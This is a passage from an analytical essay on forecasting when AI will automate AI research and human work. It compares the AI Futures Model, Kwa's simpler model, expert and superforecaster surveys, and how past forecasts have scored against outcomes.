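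The forecasters originally set the level for an Automated Coder by extending METR's time-horizon trend and guessing which horizon would be long enough to replace a company's coders. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, or about ten more doublings, so at four months per doubling the choice moves the date by nearly three and a half years. By August, Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite horizon was the right one.

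The shape of the trend matters even more. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so the forecasters expect doublings to get easier as horizons grow. Ten doublings of four months each take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, all ten take 26 months, and if each takes 10% longer, they take 64. The model relates horizons to effective compute rather than to months, but its dates are just as sensitive to this assumption. When Kokotajlo assumed that doublings got no easier and changed nothing else, the model had the Automated Coder arriving five years later, in 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time seen since 2024, the date was 2030.

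Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) published the first revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, in April 2026. It moved Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks and added results for three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5.

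Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. But the change reflected a new opinion about what coding requires, and no measurement of AI could have shown whether that opinion was correct.

### Critics and a simpler rival

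Thomas Kwa objected in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and relies too much on one of them, which sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets. Changing that parameter could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and Kwa doubted that time horizons are defined well enough to determine the parameter's value.

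Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. AI does a share f of research tasks and people do the rest. This makes research labour 1/(1 − f) times as productive, so automating half the tasks doubles productivity. Kwa deliberately assumed, to be conservative, that AI never automates everything and that doublings never get easier. The median date for 99% automation was still 2032. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

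Both models point to the early 2030s, which is some reassurance that the complicated one's dates don't result from its complexity alone. But Kwa took the parameter values from other forecasting models and from asking people informally, so the two models rely on many of the same guesses. Such models are also hard to test against the past, because AI did too little research before 2025 for the main effect to show up.

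Kwa also asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model doesn't use a simpler formula for combining labour and computation. Lifland answered that the simpler formula would implausibly give unlimited progress to a company with unlimited computation and a fixed staff. Kwa found this less implausible, and thought the choice of formula made little difference over the range that matters.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the simulation published with *AI 2027*, including its assumption that doublings get easier. AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had never asked readers to trust the model completely, and that modelling combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. People can't avoid acting on some view of when AI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is implicitly betting on a date,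 because the degree has a large up-front cost and its benefit is spread over a whole career.

That is a good reason to build a model, but it doesn't show that any particular formula is right. The project later acknowledged that changes prompted by the critique might significantly move its median. With Lifland's median settings, the model it released in December 2025 moved the date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, from January 2027 to December 2031.

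About two of those five years came from giving early automation less effect. The old model had not accounted for improvements getting harder to find, and it also contained a bug. Including the computation used in experiments added another year. Random draws can't reveal errors like these because they vary only the numbers in the formulas.

### Labour uplift and revenue as anchors

In August 2026 the forecasters added two other ways to set the level for an Automated Coder. They prefer the one that uses coding uplift, which is labour uplift for software engineers alone. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the uplift minus 1 and assume it grows exponentially. The simplest version needs only the current uplift, the doubling time and the uplift at which AI could replace the coders.

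Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the target in May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 20× | May 2028 |
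| 2× | 5 months | 32× | September 2028 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | 20× | November 2027 |
| 4× | 5 months | 20× | September 2027 |
| 1.04× | 5 months | 20× | Spring 2030 |

The target of 32 is the median from the full AI Futures Model, and using it instead of 20 delays the date by only four months. This low sensitivity to the target is the main advantage over time horizons, where uncertainty about the target shifted the date by years. The drawback is that present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's developer trial, as something like a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff had estimated theirs at about 4 in an April survey. Those two figures give dates more than two and a half years apart.

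The doubling time also depends partly on which evidence and whose judgment the forecasters trust. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened that to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, deferring to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Even if staff exaggerate, the trend is reliable as long as they exaggerate by a constant amount.

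The other new anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the forecasters guess what revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. If revenue grows 10× a year, as Anthropic's recently has, a tenfold error in that guess moves the forecast date by about a year. Revenue is easier to check than uplift but is a less direct measure of coding ability, since it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company devotes to customers.

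Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the parameters for each method. The forecasters admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before choosing the uplift settings.

The forecasters also adjust the simulation's output before publishing their forecasts. Lifland moved the dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, considered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%.

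### Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate

METR's report in November surprised all of them. Lifland and colleagues estimated from it that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. (METR attributed perhaps 80% of the doubling to AI, which on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74.) In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November 2026.

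The forecasters responded by keeping the model and its parameter ranges, discarding every run that didn't match the new estimate, and taking the dates from the runs that remained. They also made several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on a 1.7× speed-up in November | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
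| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Filtering is an ordinary way to learn from data. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* used a mild form of it to forecast how much training computation transformative AI needs. Epoch AI adjusted its distribution to reflect the undisputed observation that training runs of about 10²⁵ operations had not produced such AI. The November filter, by contrast, used a disputed estimate and discarded more than 96% of the simulation runs.

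Filtering the runs can correct badly chosen parameters. If the forecasters had set the growth of AI's research taste too low in most runs, the surviving runs would mostly be those with faster growth, and their dates for later milestones would be earlier in keeping with that growth. Moving every forecast forward by a year wouldn't make that adjustment.

It doesn't remove measurement error. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 1,000 runs have a speed-up of 1.7 and the other 960 have one of 1.2, and that METR would arrive at its estimate half the time if the truth were 1.7 and a tenth of the time if it were 1.2. METR's estimate would then fit 20 of the fast runs and 96 of the slow ones, so the fast runs should get about 17% of the weight, whereas a strict filter gives them all of it. If METR would arrive at its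 estimate only 1% of the time when the truth was 1.2, the fast runs should get 68%. The rarer a result is among the simulated runs, the more accurate the measurement must be to justify discarding the other runs.

Filtering the runs also cannot add an explanation that the model's formulas leave out. The original model divided a company's computing power in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders, so it had no runs in which Anthropic shifted chips to experiments. Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to that shift. The runs that remain after filtering must reach 1.7 in some other way, mainly through more capable AI labour, and they then forecast rapid gains from that labour. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reasons their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusions.

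The filtered median is earlier than the simple extrapolations because it includes further acceleration from automation, and because in the typical surviving run, AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median researcher. The evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks that a computer can check, but METR's researchers graded AI-designed tests and found none of them useful.

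The dates in the filtered forecast moved later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because runs matching only the November figure had typically been growing even more steeply. The forecast is not yet stable, since adding one earlier data point shifted it, and the May figure is itself an estimate.

All but one of the extrapolated dates in the table don't account for further speed-up from automation, which should make them too late, but the date based on staff reports could be too early if staff overestimate their uplift. The extrapolations also share much of their evidence, which comes from one company, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent methods would be.

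METR's estimate may also have been faster than Kwa's simpler model allows. Cotra's rough estimate of a tenfold labour uplift corresponds to AI doing 90% of the research. Even if AI did 50% in January 2026, the highest share Kwa allowed, and automation was the fastest in Kwa's range, effective compute would have to rise 27-fold for that share to reach 90%. At the model's initial growth rate of about 13-fold a year, that would take until spring 2027. A threefold uplift fits comfortably within Kwa's ranges, and would be enough if Anthropic had also tripled its computation for experiments. The size of the simpler model's error therefore depends on how much computation Anthropic used for experiments, which it has not published.

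The forecasters chose dates less extreme than the filtered median. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, they all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. For someone whose limit is AI that could do any office job, there is a roughly even chance that AI will cross that limit within thirteen months.

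Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that forecast dates should move earlier, but gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance. He worried that some people were overreacting, because observations of past progress are noisy and a small change in the rate of acceleration can shift a date greatly. He also thought much of the revision was overdue, because AI companies had been describing rapid internal progress for months.

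The filtered forecast gives about even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. If none has appeared by then, the odds that this forecast is right, relative to any forecast that ruled out so early a date, should fall by about half.

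## What experts and forecasters predict, and how past forecasts scored

The forecasters who run the AI Futures Model expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027. Larger groups have answered the broader question of when AI will be able to do nearly all human work, and their median dates range from 2032 to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, found a similar gap between methods. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers available at the time gave 2047 for a comparable milestone.

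### Dates from four groups

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming they do, in what year. The median expert put the probability at 80% and, assuming agreement, the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

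The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' overall forecast is later. Multiplying the 80% chance that it does by the 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if so gives a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 on a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures. This is approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

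National-security practitioners expect AGI much sooner than LEAP's experts do. In a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median best guess was 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040. By the same multiplication, LEAP's median expert gives only about a 20% chance by 2039. The national-security sample may lean towards people who already took AI seriously.

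Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers 2,778 of them gave in autumn 2023. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled forecast was a 10% chance of reaching it by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, if nothing seriously disrupted science.

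AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". For at least one task, though, they did not expect AI any sooner. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The date in the 2023 survey was 2050, although the two figures may come from different ways of pooling the answers.

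| Who answered | When | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| National-security practitioners | 2026 | AGI | 2032 (best guess) |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists, assuming they do before 2100 | 2050 |
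| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as above | 2047 |

The public expects slower AI progress than experts or superforecasters do. LEAP asked all three groups when an AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The public's median was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public also expected AI to have a smaller effect on society by 2040. On a scale where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9, the public's average forecast was 7.25, the superforecasters' 7.89 and the experts' 8.06. People who don't expect AI to reach their limit for another decade have little reason to think about that limit now.

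Researchers' forecasts barely changed for years, then moved sharply earlier. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a poll first published in 2014, found a median of 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts' surveys gave 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported 2060 from researchers newly contacted in 2019, while people who had also answered in 2016 pushed their date from 2062 to 2076. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, the AI Impacts date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

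### Predicting what a panel will agree on

LEAP asks what panellists will agree on so that the institute can score the forecasts later. If it simply asked when AGI will arrive, people could still be arguing in 2050 about who was right. A panel vote settles the question, but it means the forecasts are about people's opinions of AI rather than AI itself.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, illustrates the difficulty with an earlier LEAP question about whether progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that the panel is 90% likely to call progress rapid if it is and 20% likely if it isn't. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%, well above the 23% chance the expert gives to rapid progress itself.

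The actual wording complicated things further. LEAP asked what percentage of panellists would choose each option, and the best single answer depends on how the institute scores it. In titotal's example, an expert with similar beliefs should answer about 35% if the score penalises squared error, as LEAP's does, and about 20% if it penalises absolute error. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

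The institute's report originally described the average answer, 23%, as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after titotal and others complained, but Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported the figure as a chance. The institute's researchers defended the format, saying that they trust the panel as a whole more than any one member, and that an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what the others will say. They also argued that the problem had little effect on the report's five main findings, because each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal proposed asking both questions, one to learn what people believe and one to score.

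Another critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), argued that even the slowest of the survey's three scenarios described something close to AGI by the end of 2030. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Respondents who expected much less progress had no suitable option, and seeing only fast scenarios may have raised other respondents' estimates.

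The 2026 AGI question avoids two of these problems because it asks for a probability and doesn't make people choose between scenarios. It still depends on a majority vote, which seems more likely to come late than early because members would need time to check a system against such a broad definition. The panel's experts therefore probably expect the first qualifying system somewhat before 2050.

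### How wording and pooling move the date

In the 2023 survey, the wording of the question alone shifted the date by almost 70 years. The pooled forecast was 2047 among researchers asked about machines doing every task, and 2116 among those asked about machines doing every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so AI that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations shouldn't be later.

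Grace and colleagues don't know why the task and occupation questions drew different answers. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and were asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, so they had just been thinking about hard cases. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, though the instructions were to consider only feasibility.

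The survey also asked for dates in two formats. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years until each. The other half were given fixed numbers of years and estimated a probability for each. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. The headline date of 2047 combines the two formats, which separately give roughly 2040 and 2057.

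The raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) also show that forecasts depend on how the question is asked. The median answer was 20 years when respondents had to name a date for a 50% chance, but 30% when they had to give the chance within 20 years. The inconsistency was worse for occupations, where the first format gave a 50% chance in 70 years and the second gave a 10% chance within 50 years. Nobody yet knows which format gives more accurate forecasts.

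Grace and colleagues combined the answers by fitting a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three points, then averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found that such errors hardly affect the pooled result.

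A combined forecast can depend heavily on whether it uses the mean or the median. Suppose five people give probabilities of 1%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 90% for some year (invented numbers). The mean is 31% and the median is 5%. A few confident people can raise the mean probability for early years, and a few doubters can lower it for later ones. Averaging the years people give, instead of the probabilities, would be useless because a few enormous answers can dominate the mean. For a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70.

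Adamczewski combined the task and occupation questions and took medians, which gave a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. So the same survey can give a median of either 2047 or 2073. Adamczewski has very little confidence that medians are better than means here, but is much surer that reports should show how far experts disagree. A quarter of the experts put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and a quarter put it above 60%.

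Forecasts also depend on who responds. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the other respondents. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and a reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that those with little concern about AI's risks were less likely to open the invitation. The survey team took steps to limit this bias, but no adjustment can fully account for the views of people who didn't answer.

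### Forecasts for 2025

Long-range forecasts can't be scored for decades, but the same kinds of people have made many forecasts that can be scored now. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most found the survey through its newsletter and social media, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

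| Measure | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
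| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters' errors on benchmark scores varied in direction and size. Measured in log-odds, they overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by about as much as they underestimated the OSWorld score, and they underestimated the Cybench score by nearly twice as much. Some had judged Cybench hard without extrapolating from its past scores, and others had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might draw scrutiny.

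The revenue forecast was only about half of the actual figure. The $4.7 billion starting figure was OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far short of the actual revenue.

Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, but it did. They had doubted that a model could help an expert invent a new threat or give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Either ability would have met the standard for a high rating, and GPT-5.2 seems to have the second. Yet forecasters expected public concern to rise several times more than it did. Most Americans are uneasy about AI, but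 very few call it the country's biggest problem.

### Forecasts for 2026

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon soon looked too slow. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3.1 hours. This exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, almost eight months before the end of the year.

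The panellists seem to have assumed too slow a growth rate. Going from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December 2026 takes 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months. METR originally estimated that rate for 2019 to early 2025, but the horizon of recent models had been doubling about every four months. At that faster pace, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of 2026. Todd, who is also on the panel, had predicted 6 hours.

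The experts' median forecast of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon implies an even sharper slowdown. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes another 1.2 doublings, so reaching eight hours in 2030 would mean a doubling time of about two and a half years or more. Under Whitfill and colleagues' theory, horizons would grow at roughly that rate if spending on training stopped growing. AI may already have reached eight hours. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, the work-week horizon that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra corresponds to about 7 to 10 hours at 80% success.

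AI also progressed faster in programming and mathematics than the panel predicted. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Todd had predicted 23%, and reports that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was also more optimistic than most. The best score was 94% by September 2026.

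Forecasts were furthest off on open mathematics problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, about 28 years before the researchers' median date. LEAP's experts had been less pessimistic but disagreed widely. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

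Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of the year may be too high.

Forecasts of small effects on the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This is consistent with the surprise over revenue, because $100 billion a year is only about a third of one percent of US output. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% forecasters expected, but most tasks were still done without it.

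Todd's review of the 18 months to October 2026 found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd's own forecasts were wrong partly because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress continued on the new trend. Superforecasters have since become more optimistic, and they now expect AI to reach the eight-hour milestone sooner than the experts do.

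Forecasters may also have underestimated acceleration. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about double the earlier pace. That is less than the threefold acceleration in the study's question, and it covers only one company, but it makes 8% look low.

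### AI 2027 and the heads of AI companies

Unlike most forecasts, *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast, compared its numbers with events and concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this figure to about 75% in July 2026.

The results behind the average vary widely. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted for a leading company, but its revenue rate at the end of the year was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. According to Todd, Anthropic's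 revenue rate was around $65 billion by September 2026, when the scenario predicted $38 billion for the largest company.

The grade depends partly on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results. They averaged within categories first, and weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace of the curve that *AI 2027* published, but that curve contained an error. Against a corrected curve, the pace was 104%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own predictions, although they published a spreadsheet of predictions and outcomes that others can check.

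In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was already speeding up AI progress as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. This is consistent with the lower grades, which average many measures over a longer period, while the calculation covers only the speed-up from AI. Although progress ran at 75% of the pace it predicted, *AI 2027* was more accurate than most forecasts.

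The heads of AI companies have mostly been too optimistic. Todd found that events they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, although Anthropic reported passing that figure for its own code in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

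Five predictions are too few for a reliable score, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are likely to be extreme. Todd's examples aren't a random sample either. Together, both sets of examples suggest that company leaders' predictions about specific technical abilities have come true months to a year or so late, while predictions about whole professions have been much less accurate.

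### From next year's benchmarks to distant dates

Epoch AI tested whether people who expect AGI soon were also better at predicting benchmark results for 2025, which would be a reason to trust their dates. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

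The two groups probably disagree more about what benchmark scores mean than about what the scores will be. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take decades. A major reason they differ is that they disagree about how well benchmark progress indicates progress towards replacing human workers. Someone could therefore predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about AGI by decades, in either direction. Even this unusually bullish group underestimated revenue by half, although revenue might seem a better test because it measures usefulness.

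The researchers' mathematics forecast is one of the few long-range predictions that can already be checked, and it was wrong by almost three decades. The 2047 date for AI that can do every task comes from the previous round of the same survey, whose respondents were wrong about mathematics by about 24 years, so it deserves less trust than the size of the survey suggests. But 2047 isn't necessarily wrong by as much, because AI can do every task only once it can do the hardest ones. In 2023 researchers expected it to take 17 years before a machine could wire a new house, and progress in mathematics is weak evidence of when that will happen.

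LEAP's AGI forecasts also predate some of the evidence that has changed people's minds. The survey closed in May 2026, before the Millennium Prize result and METR's report on Anthropic. In November, Mowshowitz collected reactions to that report from many sceptics and from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. But people who announce a new forecast are more likely than a typical panellist to have changed their minds. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact on society after nine months, 74% of those who answered both times moved their forecast by no more than one point on the ten-point scale.

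## What makes the crossing date uncertain

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do nearly all human work. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* concludes that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world. But better evidence on some questions would narrow the range of crossing dates much more than on others. To identify those questions, it helps to consider separately how far AI is from the crossing and how fast it is approaching.

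### Distance and speed

Let Δ be the distance from the frontier up to a person's acceptable level, and g the rate at which frontier capability grows. If g stays constant, the waiting time is

T = Δ / g

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

ln T = ln Δ − ln g

If the errors in the two estimates are independent, their variances on the logarithmic scale add:

Var(ln T) = Var(ln Δ) + Var(ln g)

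Suppose someone's limit is 20 points above the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This distance is invented, because nobody has placed a person's limit on the index. The table shows how many months the frontier would take to rise 10, 20 and 40 points.

| Distance to the limit | 7 points a year | 14 points a year | 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 17 | 9 | 4 |
| 20 points | 34 | 17 | 9 |
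| 40 points | 69 | 34 | 17 |

Doubling the gap between current AI capability and the level people accept delays the crossing as much as halving the growth rate of capability does. Vagueness about what people accept can therefore matter as much as disagreement about AI progress.

The growth rates in the table roughly span the current evidence. Models without reasoning training gained about 6 points a year, the frontier has gained 14 a year since 2024, and Anthropic's recent pace is near 29 on one reading of METR's chart. The range for the limit, 10 to 40 points, is narrower than the evidence for it warrants, because the limit comes from a poll and "more intelligent than the average person" could describe a level that AI passed years ago or one that it hasn't reached.

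Suppose a forecaster's estimates of the distance to the limit and the growth rate are each typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the estimated wait is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7 rather than 4. For a central estimate of 17 months, that gives a range of 6 to 46 months. Better measurements that cut the growth-rate error to a factor of 1.3 would reduce the combined error only to a factor of 2.1, because vagueness about the limit would account for about 87% of the remaining variance.

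If the limit is vague by a fixed number of points, that vagueness matters more than the error in the growth rate when the limit is near, and less when it is far away. For example, if we know the limit to within 10 points and the growth rate to within a third, the two errors matter about equally when the limit is 30 points away.

The formula applies only to limits above the frontier. If a person's limit could be above or below the frontier, AI may already have crossed it, and measuring how fast AI is improving cannot show whether it has.

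### The limit and its drift

A limit can sound technical and still be vague enough to move the crossing date in either direction. For example, someone might accept AI until it can do a month of a programmer's work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks with easily checked results as on METR's tasks, and plausibly more than 100 times. On randomly selected tasks from inside AI companies, they are a third to half as long as on METR's. Time horizons on the two kinds of work therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or between five and six doublings. If they double every 105 days, AI would cross the limit about a year and a half earlier on easily checked work than on ordinary work.

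Forecasters have similar trouble with their own milestones. Kokotajlo was unsure whether an Automated Coder needs a one-month or a 100-year time horizon, and the difference changed his forecast by nearly three and a half years.

The limit can also change as the frontier approaches it. If the frontier gains g points a year and the limit rises by d, the frontier closes a gap of Δ points in Δ/(g − d) years. With a limit 20 points away and a frontier gaining 14 a year, a limit that rises 4 points a year extends the wait from 17 months to 24, while one that falls 4 points a year shortens it to 13. If the limit rises as fast as the frontier, AI never crosses it.

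Nobody has measured d, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason to expect drift. They found that people who see AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally put more weight on safety, and concluded that preferences will probably change as people experience AI's effects. They compare AI with nuclear energy, where major events have strongly affected opinions about regulation. If AI is similar, people's limits may stay the same for years and then drop after an accident, and a constant d would not capture this.

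Drift also undermines the assumption that the two errors are independent. The full formula has another term:

Var(ln T) = Var(ln Δ) + Var(ln g) − 2 Cov(ln Δ, ln g)

If rapid progress alarms people and they lower their limits, short distances occur together with high growth rates. The covariance is then negative, and the possible dates are spread more widely than the simple sum implies. If people instead get used to more capable AI and raise their limits, the covariance is positive and the spread is narrower.

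### Growth rate, shape and feedback

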